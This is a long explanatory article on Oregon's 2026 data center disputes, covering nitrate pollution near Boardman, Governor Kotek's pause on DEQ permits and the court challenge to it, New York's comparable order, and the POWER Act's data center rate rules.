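Many people in the two counties can't safely drink from their own wells because the groundwater contains too much nitrate from fertilizer, animal manure and wastewater. High levels of nitrate are dangerous for infants and can lead to cancer and thyroid disease at any age. The federal limit for drinking water is 10 milligrams per liter, according to OPB (2023). Since 2024, the Oregon Health Authority has found at least 634 household wells with unsafe levels, some nearly 10 times the limit.

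The state acknowledged the problem about two decades before Amazon built its first data center in the area. The dispute is over whether data centers have made it worse.

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water that already contains some nitrate. The nitrate stays in the remaining water, so its concentration rises as the operator reuses that water. Lay compares this to boiling down sugar syrup. Many of the data centers then send their wastewater to the Port of Morrow or similar bodies, which spread it on farmland.

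The best-known measurements come from PDX90, an Amazon data center in the middle of Boardman. Lay says the city water going into it in July 2025 contained about 4.26 milligrams of nitrate per liter, well within the federal limit for drinking water. The water coming out in August contained five times as much, which would be about 21 milligrams per liter, or twice the limit. Lay concedes that the two samples may not have come from the same water.

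Amazon replies that "we don't add nitrates to that water" and that the water it returns is a very small fraction of the region's water system. The Seattle Times' *News Break* (2026), a classroom worksheet based on the paper's coverage, quotes the statement and reports that the port supplied Amazon with 136 million gallons in 2024.

Lay and Amazon can both be right. Evaporating four-fifths of the water makes the nitrate in the rest five times as concentrated without changing the amount of nitrate. The effect on groundwater depends on how much nitrate ends up on each field, and when. Crops take up nitrate while they are growing but take up little in winter, when more of it can sink into the ground. According to an investigation cited in *Amazon to pay $20.5 million settlement over northeast Oregon nitrate pollution* (Baumhardt, 2026), the port spread too much wastewater in winter for years.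 Most of the wastewater the port handles comes from sources other than Amazon, since its main water customers are farms and food processors.

Data centers have therefore plausibly added to the problem, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Food & Water Watch's *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium* (2026) claims that data centers have "supercharged" the contamination, while Amazon suggests that its share is too small to matter. Two samples from one site can't support either position.

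The courts may not resolve the question. Several residents sued the port in February 2024, and the case grew to 17 defendants, including Amazon, farms and food companies. In March 2026 Amazon agreed to pay $20.5 million without admitting guilt. On March 31 the residents' lawyers asked the court to approve the deal, according to Hagens Berman's *$20.5M Settlement Reached with Amazon Data Services, Inc* (2026). Madison Ranches, one of the farms, settled for $6.2 million in August and also admitted no wrongdoing, according to Figueroa's *Oregon farm to pay $6.2 million in settlement* (2026).

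A three-week jury trial of the remaining claims is due to begin in May 2027 (Figueroa, 2026, *Federal judge clears path for Eastern Oregon nitrate pollution lawsuit*). The port is still a defendant, so evidence about the wastewater it took from data centers could come out at trial. But Amazon has paid to settle, so the jury will not decide how much it contributed to the pollution.

### Amazon's testimony and Jim Doherty's answers

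At the House committee hearing on September 8, Courtney Lee, a senior policy manager at Amazon Web Services, talked about the streaming services and apps that run in data centers and the billions of dollars Amazon had invested in rural communities. "This is critical to how we live and work," she said. She told legislators that Amazon had invested in wind and solar projects in the region and was paying for improvements to the electrical system, which she said would protect other customers from higher rates.

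Lee also said that an Amazon data center uses less water than local agriculture. This is surely true, but it compares one facility with thousands of acres of irrigated crops. It also leaves out the nitrate problem, which depends on what is in the wastewater as well as how much water the data center uses.

The committee's chair, Rep. Mark Gamba, asked about generative AI. Sheena Sharma, an economic development manager, replied that Amazon had come to Eastern Oregon before the "latest generative AI craze" and would not say how many of its data centers there or elsewhere in the state were dedicated to AI. Other sources disagree. The State of Oregon's *Data Centers Overview* (February 2026) includes a slide that reads "No (0) AI DCs?", while Lay describes the data centers in the two counties as predominantly AI facilities. The same building can run AI and ordinary cloud services, so there may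 be no clear count of AI data centers. Amazon could still have said roughly how much of its computing power in Oregon went to AI. Without that figure, legislators can't tell how much of the growth comes from AI.

Doherty wasn't persuaded. He worried that Amazon would worsen the nitrate crisis by concentrating the nitrate in the groundwater, as Lay also argues. He also said the company ran its generators far more than the 12 hours a year that Lee had claimed. The available evidence favors Amazon on this point. DEQ describes normal operation as a 30-minute test every two weeks, or 13 hours a year, plus an annual test under load. Doherty gave no figures in Sierra's article. Operators must keep records and report to DEQ, so the actual hours could be checked.

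Amazon receives large tax breaks and then donates to local causes. Using presumably illustrative figures, Doherty told Sierra that if a company pays 10 cents on the dollar and then hands over another 10, "that's not philanthropy."

Doherty, a Republican who lost a 2026 primary for a state House seat, thought the issue could unite rural and urban Oregon. "The honeymoon is over," he said. An OPB poll in the fall found that nearly two-thirds of likely voters statewide favored a temporary ban on data centers. Opinion in the two counties is harder to judge. KTVZ reported that Sen. Mike McLane, who represents several Eastern Oregon counties, told colleagues during the debate over tax breaks earlier in the year that data centers were not a nuisance in Morrow or Umatilla County. Yet Oregon Rural Action announced on July 31 that it would seek a moratorium covering the same area, News From The States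 reported.

The counties could stop the expansion themselves, by Sykes's own argument, if local opposition were strong enough to change the commissioners' minds. There was little sign of opposition that strong by November. On November 5, three residents spoke at a planning commission meeting in Irrigon. One of them, farmer Barrett Dash, asked what good 11 data centers had done for a town of 2,000 people that still had no grocery store. The same evening in Boardman, 14 miles away, Morrow County officials and Amazon representatives held an event to promote data centers, where county planning staff put up a display on how to get one approved.

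## The October pause on air and water permits

On Friday, October 9, a month after the rally, Kotek wrote to DEQ director Leah Feldon and told her to pause air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. This step affected private land as well. The effect on any one project depends on which permits it needs and how far DEQ has progressed in reviewing them.

### Why a data center needs an air permit

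A data center needs an air permit because its diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and fine particles. In July, Loyd counted 2,482 large generators at Oregon's 39 permitted data center campuses, with a combined capacity of 6,328 megawatts, up from 135 megawatts in 2012.

A data center without diesel generators, such as the battery-backed campus Verrus plans in Salem, might not need an air permit, though it could still need a water permit.

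### How DEQ decides on an air permit

The company first applies for an Air Contaminant Discharge Permit, which covers construction and operation. Oregon issues this permit to "minor" sources of pollution, and about 2,500 facilities have one, according to Oregon DEQ's *Air Quality Permitting Improvement Initiatives* (2025). About 100 "major" sources, such as pulp mills and power plants, need a stricter permit under Title V of the federal Clean Air Act.

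A data center counts as a major source of air pollution at 100 tons a year of any common pollutant covered by federal air standards. A large campus could exceed that threshold if it ran all its generators all year, so the company accepts legal limits on their use to remain a minor source. Regulators call such a facility a "synthetic minor" source. Loyd says no data center in Oregon is a major source.

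DEQ then uses the permit to cap the tons of each pollutant that the whole site may emit in a year and the grams that each generator may emit per kilowatt-hour. The permit also restricts operating hours, fuel or both. No generator may run for more than 100 hours a year outside emergencies, and most permits set a lower limit.

Data centers normally stay far below 100 hours, since routine testing takes about 12 or 13 hours a year. The required minimum is even lower, at 30 minutes a month for each generator, according to Ehrlich.

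The fuel limit, around 700,000 gallons a year for each campus, is also well above what data centers burn. DEQ requires any facility that emits more than 2,500 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year to report them, and every data center was below that level in 2025. Burning a gallon of diesel releases about 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so no data center can have burned much more than 250,000 gallons that year.

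The next step is a health assessment under Cleaner Air Oregon, the state's program for toxic air pollutants. The company estimates how much its emissions would raise the risk of cancer and other illnesses nearby, and DEQ compares the estimate with set "risk action levels." New facilities have had to do this since 2018, and since 2021 they have also had to show that they won't raise pollution in the surrounding air above the general air quality standards.

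DEQ can require the same assessment from an older site. In June 2024, it told Amazon to assess PDX-4, a Boardman data center that opened in 2013 and has 98 generators (Oregon DEQ, 2024). The process took almost 18 months. Amazon submitted a revised report on December 12, 2025, and DEQ approved it five days later, according to the department's page on the site.

Once DEQ has drafted a permit, it publishes the draft and asks for comments, and residents can request a hearing. The subject is narrow. The permit for an Amazon data center in Hermiston, for example, regulated generator emissions during maintenance, testing and other approved non-emergency use, according to the Hermiston Herald's *DEQ requests comments on air quality permit for Hermiston data center*. Residents worried about nitrate or electricity rates would have to raise those concerns elsewhere.

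After the comment period, DEQ decides whether to issue the permit. The department had been trying to speed up permitting before Kotek's letter. By November 2025 it had a permit template for data centers and a team that only wrote permits, and it had extended the terms of certain permits from five years to ten.

### Generators in an emergency

The permit limits are weakest in a blackout, when the generators pollute most, because DEQ does not regulate emergency operation at minor sources. A data center must still keep its total annual emissions, including those from emergencies, below 100 tons of each pollutant.

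Emissions during a long blackout could exceed that limit. Ehrlich estimated that 14 campuses would emit 9 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour, or about 0.64 tons each, so an average campus would reach 100 tons after about six and a half days of continuous running. The fuel might run out sooner. DEQ's air quality administrator, Ali Mirzakhalili, told Ehrlich that he didn't think the permitted amount would last through a long emergency. If operators needed more, he said, "we're not going to stop that."

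Neither federal nor Oregon rules require pollution controls on emergency generators, because the generators are rarely used. A generator with controls can cost more than $1 million, almost twice as much as a standard one. By July, DEQ had issued none of its faster permits for data centers with cleaner generators. California, Virginia, Illinois and Washington strictly limit data centers' use of generators without controls, according to Ehrlich. Oregon could adopt a similar rule while the permits are on hold.

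### Which water permits may apply

A data center's water permit depends on where its wastewater goes. A site that discharges to land, for example by spreading water on fields, needs a Water Pollution Control Facility (WPCF) permit from the state. A site that discharges to a river or another body of surface water needs a federal permit, which DEQ issues under the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES). Small dischargers can use a standard "general" permit, while larger ones need an individual permit written for the site. Kucinski (2026), in *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers*, gave the Advisory Committee these thresholds:

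| Permit | Discharge to | Gallons per day |
|---|---|---|
| WPCF general permit | Land | Up to 25,000 |
| WPCF individual permit | Land | More than 25,000 |
| NPDES general permit | Surface water | Up to 500,000 |
| NPDES individual permit | Surface water | More than 500,000 |

Many data centers avoid these permits by sending their wastewater to a city sewer. Hermiston, Boardman and Umatilla have data centers on their sewer systems, as do Portland, Hillsboro and The Dalles. The city gives the data center permission to discharge, and the city's treatment plant needs the DEQ permit. A new data center can send the plant more water, warmer water or different chemicals, so the city may have to ask DEQ to change its permit.

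### Kotek's letter to DEQ

In her letter, Kotek told DEQ to pause permits for the data centers themselves and to stop processing applications from cities and counties to renew or modify wastewater permits to accommodate data centers, according to OPB. The Port of Morrow also takes data center wastewater but is neither a city nor a county, so it is unclear whether that part of the letter applies to it.

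The pause covers both state and federal permits. *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line* (McNamara, 2026) lists NPDES and WPCF permits for water, and Air Contaminant Discharge and Title V permits for air. No Oregon data center currently needs a Title V permit, but including it prevents developers from getting around the pause by applying as a major source.

News reports mention no exemption for small data centers or for those with cleaner generators. New York paused some permits in July, but only for facilities of 50 megawatts or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). In practice, Oregon's pause also affects large data centers most, since small ones may not need a DEQ permit.

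The letter appears to be an order rather than a request. OPB wrote that Kotek "directed" Feldon to pause the permits, and a DEQ spokesperson later said regulators were following the governor's order. It is now up to a court to decide whether she had the power to give that order.

The pause lasts a little under nine months and ends on July 1, 2027, the same day as the state-land pause. Kotek told Feldon she wanted time to consider the Advisory Committee's recommendations and wanted to "provide space for policy and/or regulatory reforms" in the 2027 legislative session. Neither reason depends on a finding that a particular data center would pollute too much. The committee has since delivered its report, so the pause now mainly gives Kotek and the legislature time to act.

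Kotek did not announce the letter, although she had announced the much weaker state-land pause to a cheering crowd. Oregon Rural Action obtained a copy and shared it by email on Tuesday, October 13. That evening Kotek debated her Republican opponent, state Sen. Christine Drazan, for the last time before the election. Drazan had repeatedly attacked her for supporting data center tax breaks, according to The Corvallis Advocate, and Kotek could have cited the letter in response. It isn't clear why she didn't announce it.

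### The Amazon application at Boardman

The clearest test of the pause is an Amazon hyperscale data center at Boardman, whose air permit DEQ opened for public comment in early September. The project may be PDX 154, the campus beside the Boardman Airport that the county's planning commission approved on March 31, but news reports on the air permit don't give the project's name.

If it is PDX 154, it may need a water permit too. Beaver reports that the plans include two 2-acre wastewater evaporation ponds, an 8-acre stormwater pond and a septic drain field. The planning commission required Amazon to limit the effects of its wastewater and stormwater, but a county's approval doesn't replace a DEQ permit.

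According to Oregon Rural Action, which opposes the project, residents sent DEQ dozens of comments asking for an in-person hearing on the air permit, and 700 people signed a petition for one. The group said the final decision was up to Feldon and that the pause could affect it.

DEQ's description of how it applies the pause suggests that the Boardman permit is covered. In November, spokesperson Antony Sparrow told OPB that the department works on a draft permit until it reaches the public comment stage and then stops. The Boardman permit had already reached that stage, so DEQ would probably not issue it before July unless Kotek changes her mind or a judge intervenes. No decision on the permit had come to light by early December.

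In the short term, the pause is better for the residents than a hearing, which might not have delayed the project until summer. But DEQ has not rejected the application. If the legislature does nothing, the department can take it up again in July, with most of the work already done.

Sparrow's account also means that the pause delays some projects by much less than nine months, because DEQ can keep checking applications, setting limits and reviewing health assessments. The pause doesn't delay a draft permit that wouldn't have been ready until summer 2027 anyway. When the pause ends, DEQ could have several finished drafts to publish at once, and Basin residents might have to comment on all of them in the same few weeks.

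The pause itself may not delay Amazon's possible "exascale" campus near Boardman, because the plans aren't final and an air permit may have been many months away anyway. The more serious risk to the project is that lawmakers will use the time to pass a longer moratorium or stricter rules.

### Amazon's objection

Amazon said it was disappointed. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, said Kotek had acted "abruptly, without meaningful stakeholder engagement" with workers, businesses and local governments. Kellogg said the pause would eliminate thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, halt billions of dollars in planned investment and hurt "a key source of revenue for many Oregon communities."

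The complaint about consultation seems fair, since the public learned of the letter four days after Kotek sent it, and from an opponent of the industry. The job figures are harder to accept. ECOnorthwest estimated that data center construction in Oregon had directly created about 3,900 jobs and that existing data centers directly employed 2,630 people, according to McNamara. If the construction figures are comparable, Amazon's "thousands" would be a large share of the state's data center construction jobs. That would be plausible if most building stopped, but companies can continue projects that already have permits.

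"Eliminate" is also a strong word for a delay of up to nine months. The jobs would disappear only if Amazon canceled projects or moved them elsewhere. Beaver reported in April that Amazon was working to buy 500 acres at Wallula Gap in Washington, near the Oregon border, for a $5 billion data center project. Some construction workers from Umatilla County could presumably commute there, but the property tax would go to Washington.

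The City of Umatilla put its own losses at $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure improvements, along with other contributions from data centers, OPB reported. These are large sums for a small town, but they too will be lost only if the projects never happen. If DEQ issues the permits in late 2027, the city will mostly get the money later than it expected.

### Oregon Rural Action's case

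Oregon Rural Action wanted the pause but thinks it is too weak. Lay expected it to hold up data center development until the legislature could act in the first half of 2027, "assuming it is implemented the way we think it will be." His caution was sensible, because DEQ has kept working on drafts. He told OPB that Oregon also needed new laws on data centers' water and electricity use and on their non-disclosure agreements. The group has called for a three-year statewide moratorium. At the September rally, Lay said the state needed to "hit the emergency brake," according to Food & Water Watch.

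The group argues for waiting partly because the public knows so little. In November it announced that nine local governments in Morrow and Umatilla counties, including the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County, had signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon. The agreements renew automatically every three years and remain in effect for five years after a party ends them. The group also released a 2017 email in which an Amazon representative declined to give Hermiston's city manager wastewater data unless the city signed a non-disclosure agreement.

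Ehrlich got the details of Amazon's generators from DEQ's permit files, which are one of the few ways around this secrecy. But Google asked DEQ to withhold the same information about its data centers in The Dalles as a trade secret, and DEQ agreed. Unlike a temporary pause on permits, a law requiring every company to disclose its generators would fix this.

The pause also delays the new data centers that Amazon has promised to equip with cleaner generators, while the company's older generators keep running. The case for the pause is therefore strongest if the state uses the time to write better rules.

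### What companies can still build

Sykes expected companies to follow the normal approval process, which includes getting a DEQ permit. Kotek has now paused those permits for new projects, even those on private land or with county approval. The pause should also apply to the data center proposed on federal land near Hermiston if it needs diesel generators.

The September prediction still holds for projects that already have their permits, because Kotek told DEQ to stop approving permits but did not revoke any. For example, Amazon Data Services received an air permit in August 2021 that allows it to run 112 emergency generators at PDX109 in Boardman, according to Amazon's *Response to Request for Info. (PDX109)* (2023). A company with a permit like this can install generators up to the permitted number and finish the buildings they serve, provided it also has its water permits.

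A fair amount of construction may fall into this category. Loyd's figures show that the capacity of permitted generators in Oregon rose by about 1,070 megawatts between the end of 2024 and July 2026. Some of that capacity is probably for unfinished buildings. The figures are statewide, so they don't show how much of it is in the Lower Umatilla Basin. The permit status of the three data centers coming to the City of Umatilla is also unclear.

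The pause's effect on expansions is less certain. A company that wants more generators than its permit allows needs DEQ to modify the permit, and the pause covers that. Smaller changes can also involve the department. In one letter to DEQ, Sripada, an air permitting engineer at Amazon, argued that a planned change would not violate any permit condition or raise health risks above the state's action levels. Amazon wanted DEQ to agree that no further action was necessary under Cleaner Air Oregon. It is unclear whether DEQ would treat such a request as an expansion and put it on hold until July.

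## The court challenge and the governor's legal power

On November 11, 2026, the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County asked a circuit court, Oregon's ordinary trial court, to order DEQ to resume processing data center permits. OPB reported a week later that their attorneys argue Kotek overstepped her authority when she told DEQ to stop. DEQ declined to comment. No ruling was known as of early December.

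### From an emergency declaration to a petition

Umatilla's council declared its emergency on October 20, eleven days after Kotek's letter. City manager David Stockdale wrote in a report to the council that the city shouldn't have to wait "until investments are abandoned, jobs are lost, or essential services are compromised." Councilors hoped the declaration would persuade Kotek to reverse her decision or win support from other data center towns. According to OPB, they also saw it as a possible step toward legal action.

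*Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief* (Megaw, 2026) reports that the city was worried about losing money it expected to receive later. Voters had approved a bond for a police station, and the city was counting on industrial developers to help pay for related property tax relief for homeowners. It warned that the effects of the pause could last two years or longer, and that the school, fire and hospital districts could also lose expected revenue. The effects could last much longer than the pause itself, presumably because a late permit also delays construction and the payments that follow.

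The county's commissioners voted unanimously to seek legal guidance.

In October, the city cited $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure as being at stake. In the November petition, the city and county wrote that the pause could drive away "more than $1.2 billion in additional private investment" that they were negotiating. The $1.2 billion is what companies might spend, much of it probably on equipment made elsewhere, rather than revenue for the city and county.

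OPB named only the city and the county as petitioners. Neither Morrow County nor Amazon appears to have joined them.

### The non-disclosure agreements

The public can't easily check the $1.2 billion figure because both petitioners, like other local governments, have signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon. Oregon Rural Action found the agreements through public records requests and announced them six days after the petition. The group pointed out that some of the governments that signed them were now defending the industry.

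Hermiston resident Becky Davison said in the group's press release that the data center boom was "built on a foundation of secrecy." She wanted to know how much water the data centers use, how contaminated their wastewater is and where it goes. She accused Amazon of using the agreements to hide the answers.

Companies often ask for confidentiality so that competitors and landowners don't learn their plans. That is a reasonable reason to keep a possible site secret for a few months, but a much weaker one for withholding wastewater data from Hermiston, as Amazon did in 2017, since a city with a data center on its sewer system obviously needs that data.

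Amazon has committed to stop using non-disclosure agreements, OPB reported. But the existing agreements have a five-year term, so a city that ended its agreement in November 2026 would have to keep Amazon's information confidential until late 2031, unless Amazon released it earlier, as Verrus did for Salem.

Even if a local government kept too many secrets, it could still be right that Kotek lacked the power to pause permits. The agreements matter more to the claim of harm. If the judge wants proof that the pause endangers $1.2 billion in investment, the petitioners may have to produce details of negotiations that their own residents haven't seen.

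### The case against the pause

The petitioners mainly argue that DEQ's permit rules are still in force. Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any of them, so the petitioners' attorneys say the department must keep judging each application on its merits. They call the pause a "categorical suspension" because DEQ is holding back a whole class of applications without having found anything wrong with them.

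Oregon's Administrative Procedures Act, which governs how state agencies make decisions, lets a circuit court order an agency to act if the agency has unlawfully refused or unreasonably delayed. The petitioners' request seems to fit this provision. The state can reply that DEQ has not refused anyone a permit and that a delay of less than nine months is reasonable. Environmental permits often take a long time, and the health assessment for Amazon's PDX-4 data center alone took almost 18 months. But DEQ spent that time on questions about PDX-4, whereas an application that stops at the public comment stage is delayed for reasons unrelated to the project.

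A second argument concerns how the state makes rules. The same act defines a "rule" to include an agency directive or statement that applies generally and sets policy, even if the agency doesn't call it a rule. Before adopting a rule, an agency must normally give public notice and let people comment. It can skip those steps for an urgent temporary rule, but such a rule can last no more than 180 days, and Kotek's pause is due to last 265 days.

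If the pause counts as a rule, the state has a serious problem. Its best defense may be that Kotek was only giving instructions within the government. The act exempts internal management directives, but only if they don't substantially affect the public's interests. It would be hard to argue that the pause meets that condition, since OPB reports that it would halt most data center development in Oregon.

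An Oregon court has struck down environmental policy over this kind of mistake before. In December 2023, in a case brought by the gas utility NW Natural, the Oregon Court of Appeals found the state's Climate Protection rules invalid because the state had not followed the notice requirements for facilities with Title V air permits (Feldon, 2024, *Director's Report*). The court did not decide that Oregon lacked the power to limit greenhouse gases. The state repeated the process and adopted a new version of the program about eleven months later.

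That ruling helps the petitioners only if a judge accepts that Kotek's letter, or DEQ's response to it, amounts to a rule. The NW Natural case involved formal rules, so that question did not arise. It was also brought directly in the Court of Appeals, where Oregon law sends disputes over a rule's validity. Umatilla and the county went to a circuit court instead, which suggests they are relying mainly on DEQ's duty to process applications.

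### The case for the pause

In a brief defense in October, Kotek's office said she had directed DEQ to pause certain permits "within the agency's administrative authority." On this view, DEQ already has some discretion over when it works on which permits, and the governor simply told it how to use that discretion.

Oregon's constitution gives the governor the state's chief executive power, and governors regularly tell agencies which work to prioritize. Kotek had ordered state energy agencies to prioritize solar and wind projects that had to begin construction by July 4, 2026, to qualify for federal tax credits. In July 2025, her office announced that she had also directed the Department of Land Conservation and Development to pause its work on new rules for farm stands (Oregon Governor's Office, 2025).

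Both examples differ somewhat from the data center pause. When an agency postpones a new rule, the old one stays in place and no applications have to wait. Giving solar and wind projects priority may slow down other applicants, but DEQ has told data center companies that their applications can't get past a certain point. The constitution also requires the governor to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the petitioners could argue that these laws include DEQ's permit rules.

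DEQ's structure raises another difficulty, because the department answers to the Environmental Quality Commission, a five-member body that adopts its rules and appoints its director. The governor appoints the commissioners, which gives her considerable influence over DEQ, but the law gives some of the formal powers to the commission. In *Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2024), the Northwest Environmental Defense Center and four other groups asked the commission to use its "statutory oversight role" to make DEQ apply its own permit rules properly. The dispute concerned an air permit for Zenith Energy, which runs a fuel terminal in Portland.

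Umatilla is now making a similar demand for the opposite purpose. Columbia Riverkeeper, one of the groups behind the Zenith petition, also helped organize the September rally for a moratorium, according to States Newsroom's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). The petition was an argument by advocates and doesn't establish what the law is. Still, a pause the commission adopted itself, with notice and a public hearing, would probably be easier to defend than one based on a letter from the governor.

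The state may have a better chance of winning if it argues that the case is premature. During the pause, DEQ keeps working on each application until it reaches public comment. Megaw reports that Umatilla has four data center projects in progress, while other reporting counted three. One is about two-thirds of the way through permitting, another is halfway, and two are still under contract. If none has reached public comment, the pause may not have stopped any of them yet. The city would presumably answer that companies are deciding now where to invest and won't wait for DEQ.

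The state could also object that a city and a county are not the companies applying for the permits. That objection would be weaker for wastewater permits, because Kotek told DEQ to stop processing cities' and counties' own requests to change their permits for data centers. A petitioner that needs such a change would have a direct stake. Amazon would be a more natural challenger on air permits, because its Boardman application has already reached public comment.

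The petitioners seem to have a fairly strong argument about procedure and a weaker one about how the pause has affected them so far. A judge could agree that Kotek used the wrong procedure and still decide that DEQ hasn't yet withheld anything from Umatilla.

### A moratorium in all but name

Kotek's own statements may prove awkward for her. When she endorsed local moratoriums, her office wrote that "the state lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium." It repeated this in September, adding the word "currently." A month later, she stopped the permits that most large data centers need. The Corvallis Advocate carried a report that she had "effectively issued a moratorium," and the trade publication DCD used the phrase "de facto data center moratorium" in the headline of *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*.

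Kotek said in September that the state lacked the power she appeared to use in October, when she paused permits. Most plausibly, she meant that the state couldn't impose a general ban on building data centers. The permit pause is narrower. Companies that already have their permits, or don't need any from DEQ, can still build, and cities and counties can still approve land use. On this reading, Kotek couldn't ban data centers but could tell a department in her own administration to wait before approving permits.

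The petitioners can answer that the difference hardly matters to a company that needs dozens of diesel generators. They might argue that if only the legislature can impose a moratorium, the governor can't achieve most of the same result by having one department withhold approval.

The judge would have to look at what the law requires of DEQ. Press releases, headlines and the governor's own description of her powers would not settle the question. The judge could find the pause unlawful without calling it a moratorium, or uphold it while accepting that it works like one.

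### Why Kotek didn't declare an emergency

The protesters who called for a state of emergency at the September rally thought Kotek had a simpler way to stop data center development.

An Oregon governor has far more power during a declared emergency. She can direct every executive agency and use the state's police powers, which are its general powers to protect public health and safety. She can also suspend agency rules that would hinder the response. Suspending DEQ's rules would answer the petitioners' complaint that Kotek left them in force. But she hasn't declared an emergency over data centers, so those powers can't support the October pause.

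State law defines an emergency broadly, as an event or "circumstance" that causes or threatens widespread loss of life, injury, human suffering or financial loss. Supporters of a declaration could point to unsafe wells in the Lower Umatilla Basin or to the exhaust that thousands of generators would produce in a blackout.

Both examples have weaknesses. The state knew about the nitrate long before Amazon arrived, and nobody has shown how much data centers add to it. The blackout hasn't happened, and a ban on new data centers would leave the existing generators in place. Opponents would also question whether the governor needs to act before the legislature can pass a new law, since data centers have been growing in Oregon for years and the legislature meets in January.

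The Oregon Supreme Court has given governors considerable freedom to act in a real emergency. In *Elkhorn Baptist Church v. Brown* (2020), it told a judge in Baker County, in Eastern Oregon, to lift an order blocking Governor Kate Brown's pandemic restrictions. The dispute was largely about time limits, and the court found that a 28-day limit in a public health law didn't apply to orders she had issued under the general emergency law. The court didn't decide whether an industry's growth counts as an emergency, and no Oregon court appears to have decided whether the growth of data centers does.

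The idea of an emergency is flexible enough that Umatilla's council declared one because the state was stopping data centers. The council cited the "threat of widespread financial loss," which is very close to the wording in state law. But a city's declaration gives it no authority over DEQ, and the council still needed to go to court to challenge the pause.

### New York's executive order

New York paused environmental permits for large data centers about three months before Oregon did. Its governor issued Executive Order No. 62, which requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing certain approvals for data centers that use or can use at least 50 megawatts. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) described the measure as unique.

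| | New York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Executive order | Letter to the director of DEQ |
| Size of data center | 50 megawatts or more | No threshold reported |
| Permits | Certain discretionary approvals, including air, water, wetlands and stormwater permits | Air and water pollution permits |
| Applications already under way | May apply if approvals were pending or incomplete on July 14, 2026 | DEQ works on them until public comment |
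| End | When the state completes an environmental impact statement | July 1, 2027 |

New York's order sets out which projects it covers, so developers can check whether theirs are included. Oregon companies had to rely on a letter that Kotek hadn't announced and later remarks by DEQ's spokesperson to learn about the pause. An executive order wouldn't have given Kotek any new power, but she could have used one to set out the exceptions and the legal basis for the pause.

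The word "discretionary" in New York's order may matter more in court. An approval is discretionary if officials have to use their judgment rather than grant any application that meets fixed requirements. New York's pause covers only discretionary approvals, so it doesn't tell officials to withhold approvals they must grant. Reports on Kotek's letter mention no such limit. Similar wording could have helped Oregon, because Umatilla's attorneys are arguing that DEQ has a duty to keep considering applications.

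New York also differs from Oregon in how it treats applications that were already under way. Projects with approvals pending or incomplete on July 14 may be paused, while those that had all their approvals by then should be unaffected. The law firm's description leaves unclear what happens to a project whose application was complete but undecided. Oregon's pause has no comparable cutoff date. An Oregon company can apply now and have DEQ review its plans, but it can't expect a final permit before July.

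The size threshold probably makes less difference, since it would do nothing for Amazon's large campuses around Boardman.

New York's pause will end when its Department of Public Service completes a "generic" environmental impact statement, a study of the effects of a whole type of project. The state can then use the findings to decide on permits. The study gives the pause an environmental purpose, but companies can't know when the pause will end, because a slow study would extend it. Oregon has no general law requiring such studies before the state approves a project, so Kotek couldn't simply have copied this part of the order.

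Kotek chose a fixed end date, July 1, that gives lawmakers time to act. Companies in Eastern Oregon can at least plan around it, and the state can tell the judge that the delay is short. The date also puts pressure on Umatilla and the county, because if the trial judge rules against them, the pause could easily expire before an appeal is decided.

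## The 2025 law on data center power rates

The permit pause is due to end in July 2027 regardless of how the court rules, but the POWER Act has no end date. The act lets companies continue building data centers but aims to keep the cost of supplying them with electricity off other customers' bills. Samayoa (2025), in *Oregon Legislature passes ‘POWER Act,’ targeting industrial energy users like data centers*, reported that the House sent the bill to Kotek on June 5, 2025. She signed it, and a year later it became a point of dispute in her reelection campaign.

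### How other customers end up paying

A utility recovers its costs from its customers, so those costs have to be split among households, shops and factories. A common method bases each group's share on how much power it uses when demand on the whole system peaks, since the utility has to build enough to meet that peak. This works reasonably well when every group grows at about the same pace, but badly when a few customers need most of the new equipment.

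In a hypothetical example, a utility's customers need 900 megawatts at the peak and pay $90 million a year for its power plants and lines. A data center then asks for 100 megawatts, and the new equipment to supply it costs $30 million a year.

| Yearly cost | Before | All costs split by peak demand | New costs charged to whoever caused them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | – | $12 million | $39 million |
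| Everyone else | $90 million | $108 million | $81 million |
| Total | $90 million | $120 million | $120 million |

When the utility splits all costs by peak demand, the data center pays 10% of the total because it accounts for 10% of the peak. Everyone else pays $18 million more than before without using any more electricity. In the last column, the data center pays the full $30 million plus 10% of the older costs, and other customers' bills fall because the data center is helping to pay for the old grid.

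A large customer doesn't always raise other people's bills. If the new equipment in this example cost less than $10 million a year, everyone else would pay less than before, even under the first method. The example also assumes that the data center stays. If it closed after three years and nobody took its place, the remaining customers could owe the whole $120 million, a third more than they paid at the start.

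Portland General Electric (PGE) told state regulators that growing demand brought in $40.8 million in extra revenue but raised its power costs by more than that. PGE was not dividing the remaining cost, about $12.4 million, according to who had caused the growth.

### What the law requires

The law applies to a "large energy use facility," which the *Oregon Revised Statutes* define as one that can use at least 20 megawatts and mainly provides data processing, web hosting or similar services. Neighboring sites under common control count as one facility, so a company can't avoid the law by dividing a campus. An ordinary factory doesn't fit the definition, although news reports often say the law covers any very large industrial user.

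The Oregon Public Utility Commission must put these data centers in a separate customer class with its own rates. It can charge the class in proportion to the cost of serving it, or charge each data center directly for its own costs. Either way, the rates must reduce the risk that other customers pay "unwarranted costs." The commission must also consider whether the rates would make it harder for a utility to meet the state's clean electricity targets.

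Each data center must sign a contract of at least 10 years and pay a minimum amount based on its projected use. These requirements apply to contracts signed since June 16, 2025, and to older ones if the utility has to make significant new investments that could raise other customers' costs.

### How the commission divided the costs

PGE's case came first. Amazon, the Citizens' Utility Board (which represents residential customers), a coalition of environmental groups, and others agreed on the outline of a new rate class called Schedule 96. They disagreed about many of the details, which the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026) settled in May.

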